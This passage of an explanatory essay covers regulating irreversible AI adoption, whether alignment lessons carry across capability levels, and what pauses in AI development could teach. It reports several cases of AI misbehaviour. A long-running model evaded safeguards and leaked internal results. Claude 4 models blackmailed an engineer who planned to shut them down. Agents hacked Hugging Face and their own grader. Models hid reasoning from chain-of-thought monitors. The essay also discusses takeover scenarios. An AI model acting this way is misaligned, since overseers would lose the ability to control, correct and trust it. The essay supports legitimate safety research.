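A planner then has a reason to expand use now, because more users produce better information for later decisions, and a reason to hold back, because people who wait can use the information that existing users are already producing. Laiho and colleagues find that the planner should expand only when confidence reaches a new high, like the investor in the first section who could not withdraw her money. This tends to mean more users than there would be without learning when confidence is low, and fewer when it is high.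 Gans finds a similar pattern for irreversible adoption.

When adopters decide for themselves, users in Laiho and colleagues' model adopt too slowly because they free-ride on one another's experience, while firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt too fast because their adoption harms others without teaching them anything. Using a real AI product may both teach and harm others, like the chemists' polluting research, so its adoption may need to be either sped up or slowed down.

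### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow information to come both from use and from the passage of time. A firm chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology at each date and can never reduce that level. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but gives more weight to gains or less weight to harms than society does.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may go by each date. Below the cap, the firm pays no special tax and decides for itself. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information, and she revises her plans for it as she learns more.

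Suppose that, in the irreversible example, the chance of harm is 20%, and use and a laboratory can each reveal the harm independently. The planner would start with 69% of uses if she could learn only from use, none if she could learn only from the laboratory, and 37% if she could learn from both. With both available, a regulator would therefore cap use at 37% in the first period, then raise the cap to 100% if no harm came to light and leave it at 37% otherwise.

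Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit is robust. The regulator doesn't know what the firm may discover privately, or exactly how the firm weighs gains against harms. Each policy has a worst result for society, which occurs under the least favourable combination of these two unknowns. A robust policy makes this worst result as good as possible.

The proof begins with a firm that knows no more than the regulator. In that case the regulator can't do better than choose the level herself, so no policy can guarantee society more than her choice would give it. The rest of the proof shows that society never does worse than this under the speed limit. If the firm goes right up to the cap, it is at the level the regulator would have chosen. If it stops earlier, it must have learned something that worries it, and since society is more cautious than the firm, society would want it to stop too.

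Suppose one more unit of use gains society and the firm 1 each if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, society loses 4 and the firm loses 2. Looking only at the present, society wants to expand use if the chance of harm is below 20%, and the firm does if it is below 33%. If the firm stops, it puts the chance above 33%, so society would also want to stop. If the firm continues, the chance may be anywhere between zero and 33%, so society may disagree, and the regulator needs a strict limit.

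Without such a limit, learning can make society worse off. If the chance of harm is 35% and the firm has no further information, it doesn't expand, and nobody loses anything. If the firm runs a weak test that catches 10% of harmful products, a clean result lowers the chance of harm to just under 33%, so the firm goes ahead. With the test, society loses 0.61 on average, counting the few cases in which the test finds the harm.

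In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) use the term "weak optimism" for cases where the firm grows more confident, but not confident enough for society to share its view. They argue that this happens naturally when harms are rare and extreme, because each period without a disaster is reassuring.

Speed limits are also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace the rest of her policy, whatever has happened so far. A policy that set the same cap but rewarded the firm for getting close to it could be just as good in the worst case. But once the firm was partway to the cap, the regulator would want to cancel the reward, because the firm would respond more readily to bad news without it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the number of possible levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust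 to the firm's learning and preferences.

These results depend on the assumption that the level can never fall. If the firm could retreat after bad news, the regulator might prefer to let it go further to learn more, as in Gans's reversible case. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open how a regulator would enforce a limit and who should set it. They add that slower growth can give people time to develop remedies, an argument AI companies also make for pacing.

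### If the harm is ruin

In all five models, society can go on making decisions after the harm appears. Suppose instead that, in Gans's reversible case, a harmful technology would cause ruin in the first period of full use, at a total loss of 100. Allowing it everywhere is then worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 1.9%. As with the ferry company's ruinous engine, the cutoff would be the same if the decision to allow the technology were binding for both periods, so the chance to learn from use is no longer a reason to adopt it faster.

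Acemoglu and Lensman get their 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median answer in a survey of experts about existential risk from AI, but the disaster in their example is one that society survives. Their gradual path relies on the assumption that this disaster would arrive on the same date however few sectors use the technology. If disaster could come only from use, years of very little use would be weak evidence of safety, and the chance in the second column of their table would hardly fall.

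Test releases protect people if the harm grows with the number of users, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume. Releasing a financial product to 5% of customers limits the possible losses. But if a single user could use an AI system to make a dangerous virus, releasing the system to 5% of people might be almost as risky as releasing it to everyone. The regulator would then need evidence before any release.

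The reasoning behind speed limits may also apply to the risk of ruin, meaning an event that ends all later choices. A firm that fears ruin less than society does would still stop short of the cap only when society also wanted it to stop. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove their theorems for gains and losses that accumulate in each period, not for ruin. The cap would also have to be set differently. Unless full use was already worth the risk, the regulator would hold the technology back until she had evidence she could still act on, whether from time, safer tests or minor failures.

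## Can alignment be learned without building more capable systems?

A regulator can get evidence about a technology before its release only if someone is able to produce it. Leading AI companies have argued that evidence about alignment comes largely from building more capable systems and studying how they behave. If so, developers are like the farmer, who could learn whether her pump was sound only by running it.

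### Four premises

The full argument for learning by building has four premises:

1. The failures that matter most appear only in more capable systems.
2. Neither weaker systems nor theory can reveal those failures in advance.
3. What developers learn from one level of capability still holds at the next.
4. People can survive the failures they meet on the way.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that many of the company's most serious concerns might arise only with systems near human level, and that researchers might make little progress on them without such systems. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, work only with large models, so researchers can't test them on small ones. Anthropic also doubted that theory could replace these experiments. Theorists had long expected neural networks to get stuck in poor solutions and fail to learn, which turned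 out to be wrong. They had not expected adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) had taken a similar position a year earlier. The company planned to try to align highly capable systems, find out what worked and what broke, and eventually build AI that could do most alignment research. It had already learned that some customers found its InstructGPT models less creative than the models they were based on, a minor point that public benchmarks had not shown.

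OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later made this a principle called "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and learning from how people use each one. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could only practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it first withheld GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. This assumes that lessons from one system apply to the next.

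Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, also writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". Yet he wants AI development to slow down, for reasons discussed below.

### Lessons that fade with distance

The premise that weaker systems can't reveal the important failures is in tension with the premise that lessons carry over from weaker systems to more capable ones. Studying current systems can help make later ones safe only if it shows developers how the later ones will fail, and the more it shows, the less developers need to build those later systems to find out.

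Both premises can hold if studying a system teaches developers much about a slightly stronger one but little about a far stronger one. Suppose ten levels of capability lie ahead, and each brings 20 new ways for a system to fail. Developers can foresee 90% of these from one level below, 81% from two levels below, and so on. If they move up one level at a time, two failures surprise them at each level, or 20 in all. If they jump straight to the top, about 83 failures surprise them. If each surprise has a 1% chance of ending in ruin, they have an 82% chance of avoiding ruin if they go one level at a time and a 43% chance if they jump.

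This is a good argument for small steps over large ones, but a weaker one for building more capable systems at all, since developers who stayed at their current level would meet none of these failures. It also assumes that surprises are equally dangerous at every level. If each surprise at the top level had a 50% chance of causing ruin, the chance of avoiding ruin by taking small steps would fall to 21%, even with only two unforeseen failures at that level.

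OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that lessons from current models may not apply to more capable ones. OpenAI warned in 2022 that after a major discontinuity, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful, and it later called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Anthropic noted that until very powerful systems exist, a world in which alignment is practically impossible might look like one in which it is easy.

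### What OpenAI learned from internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the best-documented case of learning by building. The company had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then let a limited group use it internally under monitoring. On some long tasks, the model got around OpenAI's restrictions, whereas earlier models had stopped when they met such limits.

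OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions instead of each one alone, and can pause a session and alert the user.

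OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged that all the ones they missed were minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

The case is good evidence that some failures appear only in more capable systems, and that limited use can reveal them before wide release. It is weaker evidence that no safer method would have revealed them. OpenAI's tests had suited models that worked for shorter periods, and the company now thinks tests should match the length of real tasks. Longer tests in a sealed environment might have exposed the same behaviour, much as a laboratory test could have exposed the danger of TGN1412. But OpenAI would still have needed the model to run those tests, so the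 case supports building such a model more strongly than it supports putting it to use.

The evidence that the repairs worked is also limited, because the replay was small and the model does not misbehave in the same way every time. OpenAI could not undo everything the model did. In one incident, the model published results that it should have shared only within the company, and outsiders had begun to use them before OpenAI took them down. This did little harm, but it shows that a model used only internally can still affect people outside the company.

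### Do the lessons carry over?

Anthropic saw a failure of this kind in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. Most of their safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. That had been enough for models that people used as chatbots, but it did not carry over to models that used tools and acted on their own.

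In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would carry over better. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
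|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The advice to users looked least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to advise. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations close to the test. The model trained on the advice also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on close copies of a test can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving behaviour much elsewhere, which makes the remaining problems harder to detect.

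Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with models below Anthropic's largest size. Anthropic has applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but the researchers say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also obtained useful results from small models. They used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it in about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

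That is still small compared with some past jumps between model generations. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that training GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computing power as training GPT-2.

Both studies also began with known failures. Chen and colleagues chose ten that already had public benchmarks, and Anthropic had discovered the blackmail problem in its most advanced models at the time. So small models may be enough to work out how to fix a failure, even if developers can discover some failures only in stronger ones.

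Chen and colleagues also needed a strong model, but to carry out the research rather than as its subject. OpenAI hoped in 2022 to use AI in this way, but noted that the least capable models that can speed up alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless they are aligned first.

Other evidence on whether lessons carry over is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values, and developers could not have predicted the difference from the alignment training alone.

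Pachocki describes a partial success in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

Developers may also learn about a tendency without managing to remove it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces that summer's cybersecurity incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in its reports on earlier models.

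### The first test that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mainly object to the premise that people can survive the failures. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that alignment has to work in systems that could overpower humanity, but all the evidence beforehand comes from systems that could not. People can correct mistakes made before such powerful systems exist, but may not survive the first serious mistake afterwards. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

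More experience with weak systems doesn't show how stronger ones will behave, because gaining power may itself change a system's behaviour. Suppose a system has aims that its developers would oppose, and understands its own position. It has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to win. METR's favourable judgment of Anthropic's July models rested mainly on their limited capabilities, so it would not cover such a system.

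Someone can therefore be pleased with the results so far and still expect trouble. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about later ones.

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that the gap may be crossed gradually. A system might be able to cause serious but limited harm well before it could overpower anyone, and its failures would serve as warnings. Developers could also use each generation of AI to strengthen defences, so that a later system would need greater abilities to do the same damage.

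This reply works for systems that fail openly. In one incident OpenAI described in July, the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was evading a safeguard. A system that waited for a better opportunity would give no such warning, and gradual progress would only extend its record of good behavior.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, offers a different way to narrow the gap, by distinguishing between situations instead of systems. He calls an input dangerous if a model that receives it has a real chance of going rogue successfully. Even a powerful model may have no such chance if, for example, it has no access to other computers and people check its work before using it. Developers could therefore study a powerful model in safe situations before trusting it in dangerous ones. The first of Carlsmith's four steps is to make sure a model follows instructions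 on safe inputs.

This removes one difference between the test and the real case, because the model is equally capable in both. But its opportunities still differ, so developers have to infer how it will act when it could succeed, and a model that recognises which case it is in may change its behaviour. Pachocki therefore thinks it crucial that future systems keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

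### Theory, interpretability and deliberately flawed models

If developers cannot safely rehearse the last step, they need another way to connect it to the earlier ones. Theory has the most to offer here. Engineers can send a probe to a planet that no probe has visited because they understand how the probe will move. A theory of how AI systems generalise could play the same role.

Nobody has a satisfactory one. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, this is another argument for building such AI, but it raises the same problem of whether people could trust the AI that helped them.

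Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide evidence about alignment before a failure occurs. In 2023, Anthropic imagined that its safety methods might produce models that passed even very hard tests, either because they were aligned or because they were pretending to be. It thought that telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches, but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It hoped eventually to inspect a model much as programmers review code.

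Two leading teams have since turned to nearer goals. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that, if solved, would directly help make advanced AI safe. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work that could improve safety now or within about 18 months. These changes make complete inspection a more distant prospect, but researchers can do much of the new work on existing models. Lindsey thinks this work is becoming more urgent because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

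Researchers can also build flawed models on purpose. Anthropic proposed training dangerous tendencies, such as deception, into small models too weak to do harm. Because the researchers know what they put in, they can check whether their methods find it. Anthropic hoped to measure how such tendencies changed with scale, so it could predict dangerous ones before they appeared. It did not plan to train these tendencies into models capable of serious harm.

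Suppose developers plant hidden flaws in 50 small models, and an audit finds 45 of them with no false alarms. The developers think there is a 30% chance that their next, stronger model has a hidden flaw. If the audit works equally well on that model, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. If the model hides its flaws better and the audit would catch only one in five, a clean result lowers it only to about 26%.

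Research on flawed models therefore depends on lessons carrying over to stronger systems, just as iterative deployment does. A critic who thinks that evidence from weak systems doesn't apply to strong ones can't rely on either method. But a developer who trusts such evidence enough to build the next system has less reason to say that researchers can't learn the same lesson from small models. The two methods differ in the consequences of a mistaken inference, since a researcher who learns too little from a small flawed model can still decide not to build a larger one.

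### When stronger systems are harder to read

Pachocki's examples of intertwined progress are training from human feedback, which was essential to early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If developers reward only the result and leave the reasoning alone, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the chain of thought, so people can look for them there. Developers could not monitor models this way until they had built reasoning models.

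These examples show that more capable systems have supplied useful tools. They don't show how much researchers would have learned without those systems, because the same companies worked on both capability and safety, and the two advanced together. The data on cost and production had the same weakness when output grew steadily.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring as models become more capable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He still considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore be improving their models' alignment while losing some of their ability to check it.

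The technician learned more by turning the dial further, but Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. If each step is riskier and less informative than the one before, there is less reason to take it quickly, even for someone who believes that alignment research needs capable systems.

Pachocki thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards, and he wants governments to prioritize international coordination. The extra time might still not yield enough knowledge.

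The strongest reason he sees for training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI. That argument depends on what rivals and criminals will do, and it could justify moving quickly even if developers learned nothing about alignment by doing so.

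## Does a pause in AI development produce knowledge?

Whether people would learn anything from slowing AI development, as Pachocki proposes, or from pausing it altogether depends on what they hope to learn and what they do while they wait. A common objection to both is that they would provide time but no knowledge.

A pause here means developers stop training more capable systems but can still use and study the ones they have. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" for the broader idea of moderating when developers build AIs above a given level of capability.

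### What could people learn during a pause?

| What a pause could provide | Does it come with time alone? | Does it take research effort? | Does it take more capable systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of models already built | No | Yes | No |
| News of slow-acting harms from past releases | Mostly | Some, to notice and trace them | No |
| Facts about untried levels of capability | No | Yes | Yes, except for what people can infer from existing models or theory |
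| Better safeguards, laws and agreements | No | Yes, and some of the work is slow | No |

During a pause, only what we find out about slow-acting harms comes close to learning by waiting. Past releases may have set off a harm that takes time to appear, and each month without signs of one lowers the probability that this has happened, which is called the legacy. But as with the reservoir held at 40 metres, we learn nothing from these months about higher levels. People would also keep using the released models during a pause, and could start new harms with them.

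Researchers can learn more about existing models without developing new ones. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an essay from the summer of 2026, describes how OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training. The company noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. It could have found the problem earlier by looking more closely at models it already had. A pause would have given it more time to do this, but would not have guaranteed that anyone did.

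Safeguards and institutions affect whether people can survive what they learn later, though they are not themselves knowledge about AI. *We're not ready*, an older essay on pausing, argues that information security could take years to build up. It does not estimate when breakthroughs in alignment will come, and concludes that even decades might not be enough.

### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on.

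One opponent of a pause argued that it would make alignment research worse, because researchers make progress by trying a method, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. During a pause they could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which they could already align fairly well. The opponent pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study. They worked mostly on theory and, in the opponent's view, achieved very little.

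That history shows how little researchers may learn without capable systems to study, but during a pause they would at least have had GPT-4. Later developments make the argument look stronger. For example, researchers could hardly have studied behaviour like Claude 4's blackmail in the chatbots of 2023.

The opponent also feared that when a pause ended, developers might take one large step instead of several small ones, and have less chance to learn along the way. The computing power that a given sum could buy had been doubling every two and a half years, so after a ten-year pause developers could buy 16 times as much. This is a reason to worry about long pauses that end suddenly, but at the same rate a six-month pause would have added only about 15%.

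### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes that the question was always what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so he says that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

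He thinks the answer has changed because the models have changed. He calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels and they spent that time on alignment.

So Amodei and the opponent of 2023 share the premise that a pause teaches people something only if they have capable enough models to study. Today's models may not be capable enough. In 2028, people might say that studying the alignment of 2026 models was like experimenting on bacteria. Amodei's case requires today's failures to resemble those of the systems he fears closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

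In the Hugging Face incident, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei argues that a group with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, researchers can already study a dangerous tendency in models too weak to do that much damage.

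His other reason for slowing down is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic countries coordinate the pace of development, and that governments seek a global agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing is needed and also promised to admit evaluators, as Reece (2026) reports in *Pacing the frontier*.

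### What has happened since

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House has recommended similar steps across the industry and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

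Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company wants to use the time to strengthen security and improve the model's alignment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay does not cover the rest of Anthropic's research and that the company is moving technical staff to work on safeguards.

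Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait lets researchers study a new model before developers put it to its riskiest use, which is speeding up work on the next one. Two weeks leaves little time for that study, and the failures OpenAI saw in its long-running model appeared only after people had given it long tasks.

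Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to slow down hopelessly small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the offer to slowing to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. The comparison fits a developer who learns nothing along the way. If the driver had instruments for finding the edge, she would gain something from every extra minute, though she would still be safer using them with the car parked.

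### A year or two, or many years?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied to Amodei the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The group does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI speeding up their work. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time researchers need, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

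Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate with China. The initial pause would provide more time and show China that America was serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development should resume as slowly as possible without letting China win.

The project has also estimated how long various measures would delay AI progress. The estimates are rough, and the first three are medians.

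| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used in AI research | 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days, if kept up throughout | 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| A single six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI's improvement of itself takes off |

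The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a more lasting policy.

These estimates measure delay, not learning. A six-week pause delays Anthropic by only two or three days because the rest of its research continues, but the staff it has moved to safeguards may accomplish more than that short delay suggests. Conversely, a year's delay might produce very little knowledge if nobody did more safety research.

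Much of the disagreement is about what remains to be learned. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Amodei as believing that excellent execution and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If Amodei is right, developers mostly need time to do carefully what they already know how to do, and a year or two could be plenty. If they still need fundamental discoveries, nobody can say how long to wait.

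Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives a reason to take the second view. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. But this doesn't establish how many years it would take to learn. Amodei's estimate of a year or two and Lifland's estimate of many years are both judgments about how fast a young science will advance.

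### Knowledge that research builds

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, puts research effort into a formal model. A laboratory divides its computing power among research on capabilities, research on safety, and serving customers. At full speed it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the best human experts. During that period people may permanently lose control of AI. The hazard rate, the chance of this happening in the next month if it has not happened yet, is

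hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here F is the level of capability, the pace is how quickly F rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

h(F) is state risk, which builds up with each month spent at a given capability level, because a model in use has repeated chances to do harm. k(F) is step risk, which comes with each unit of capability gained, because training a stronger model is dangerous at any speed. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard from then on.

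Slowing down prolongs exposure to state risk, but it can also produce knowledge that reduces the hazard. Suppose a laboratory needs ten months to reach the next level, with a state risk of 0.02 for each month that passes and a total step risk of 0.2 for the advance itself. The risks add up to 0.4, which gives a 33% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−0.4)). If the laboratory takes twenty months and learns nothing more, the total state risk doubles and the chance rises to 45%. If the extra time produces enough knowledge to halve both risks throughout, the chance falls to 26%. The slower pace lowers the chance of catastrophe only if it cuts the combined risk by more than a third.

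In Gan's main scenario, the laboratory starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Half of its safety learning, such as what it learns by studying models already in use, needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety research. Doubling that share to 10% therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

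Gan then considers a laboratory that moves computing power from customers to safety research, so that customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would normally get over the 18 months. Devoting a constant share of nearly 15% of computing power to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third and reducing the share step by step cuts the probability to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

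These results come from a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan includes 25% as a lower case. The laboratory in the scenario reaches every level of capability on its original date, so the whole reduction comes from more research, not from a pause. At this level of sacrifice, letting the laboratory slow its capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. With a sacrifice six times as large, slowing cuts the probability to 21%, compared with 30% if customers provide all the extra computing power.

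The scenario can't show whether a pause produces knowledge, because Gan assumes that it does. Gan starts from a judgment that the risk could fall from 75% to 40%, and sets the speed of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start produces that drop. In the main scenario, Gan also assumes that knowledge gained from weak models applies fully to strong ones. If only half of what the laboratory learned during the pause still applied to later models, the same formula would give a risk of about 57%. If none did, the risk would stay at about 75%. The benefit of a pause therefore depends on how far lessons carry from one level of capability to the next, as does the case for building in small steps.

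### Barren and fruitful pauses

A pause would produce no knowledge if nobody used it for research, and it could also produce none if it stopped the research along with everything else. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that an indefinite halt to nearly all AI development may not allow the alignment research it is supposed to provide time for. The case for a pause is also weaker when researchers have few capable models to study, as in 2023, or have already learned most of what they can from the models they have.

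A backlog of unexplained behaviour makes a pause more fruitful. Suppose that every six months developers produce a new generation of models with 30 behaviours that nobody understands, and researchers can explain 20. After three years the backlog is 60. During a pause researchers could clear it in 18 months, after which more waiting would teach them little about those models.

AI systems that do research change this calculation. If they triple the researchers' speed, to 60 behaviours every six months, a pause clears the backlog in six months. Without a pause it would take a year, so the researchers might not need one. But suppose AI also speeds up development, so that a new generation arrives every two months. Then 90 new behaviours appear every six months, and the backlog grows by 30 even with the faster research. A pause is most useful when AI speeds up the building of new models more than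 the study of existing ones. Carlsmith similarly argues that even if AI systems do most of the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have.

A single company can create that time only if it is ahead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and the time runs out when rivals catch up. Amodei says America's leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A longer pause would need rules that bind several companies or countries and stop capability research while allowing safety research. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Gan adds that genuine safety research can also make models more capable.
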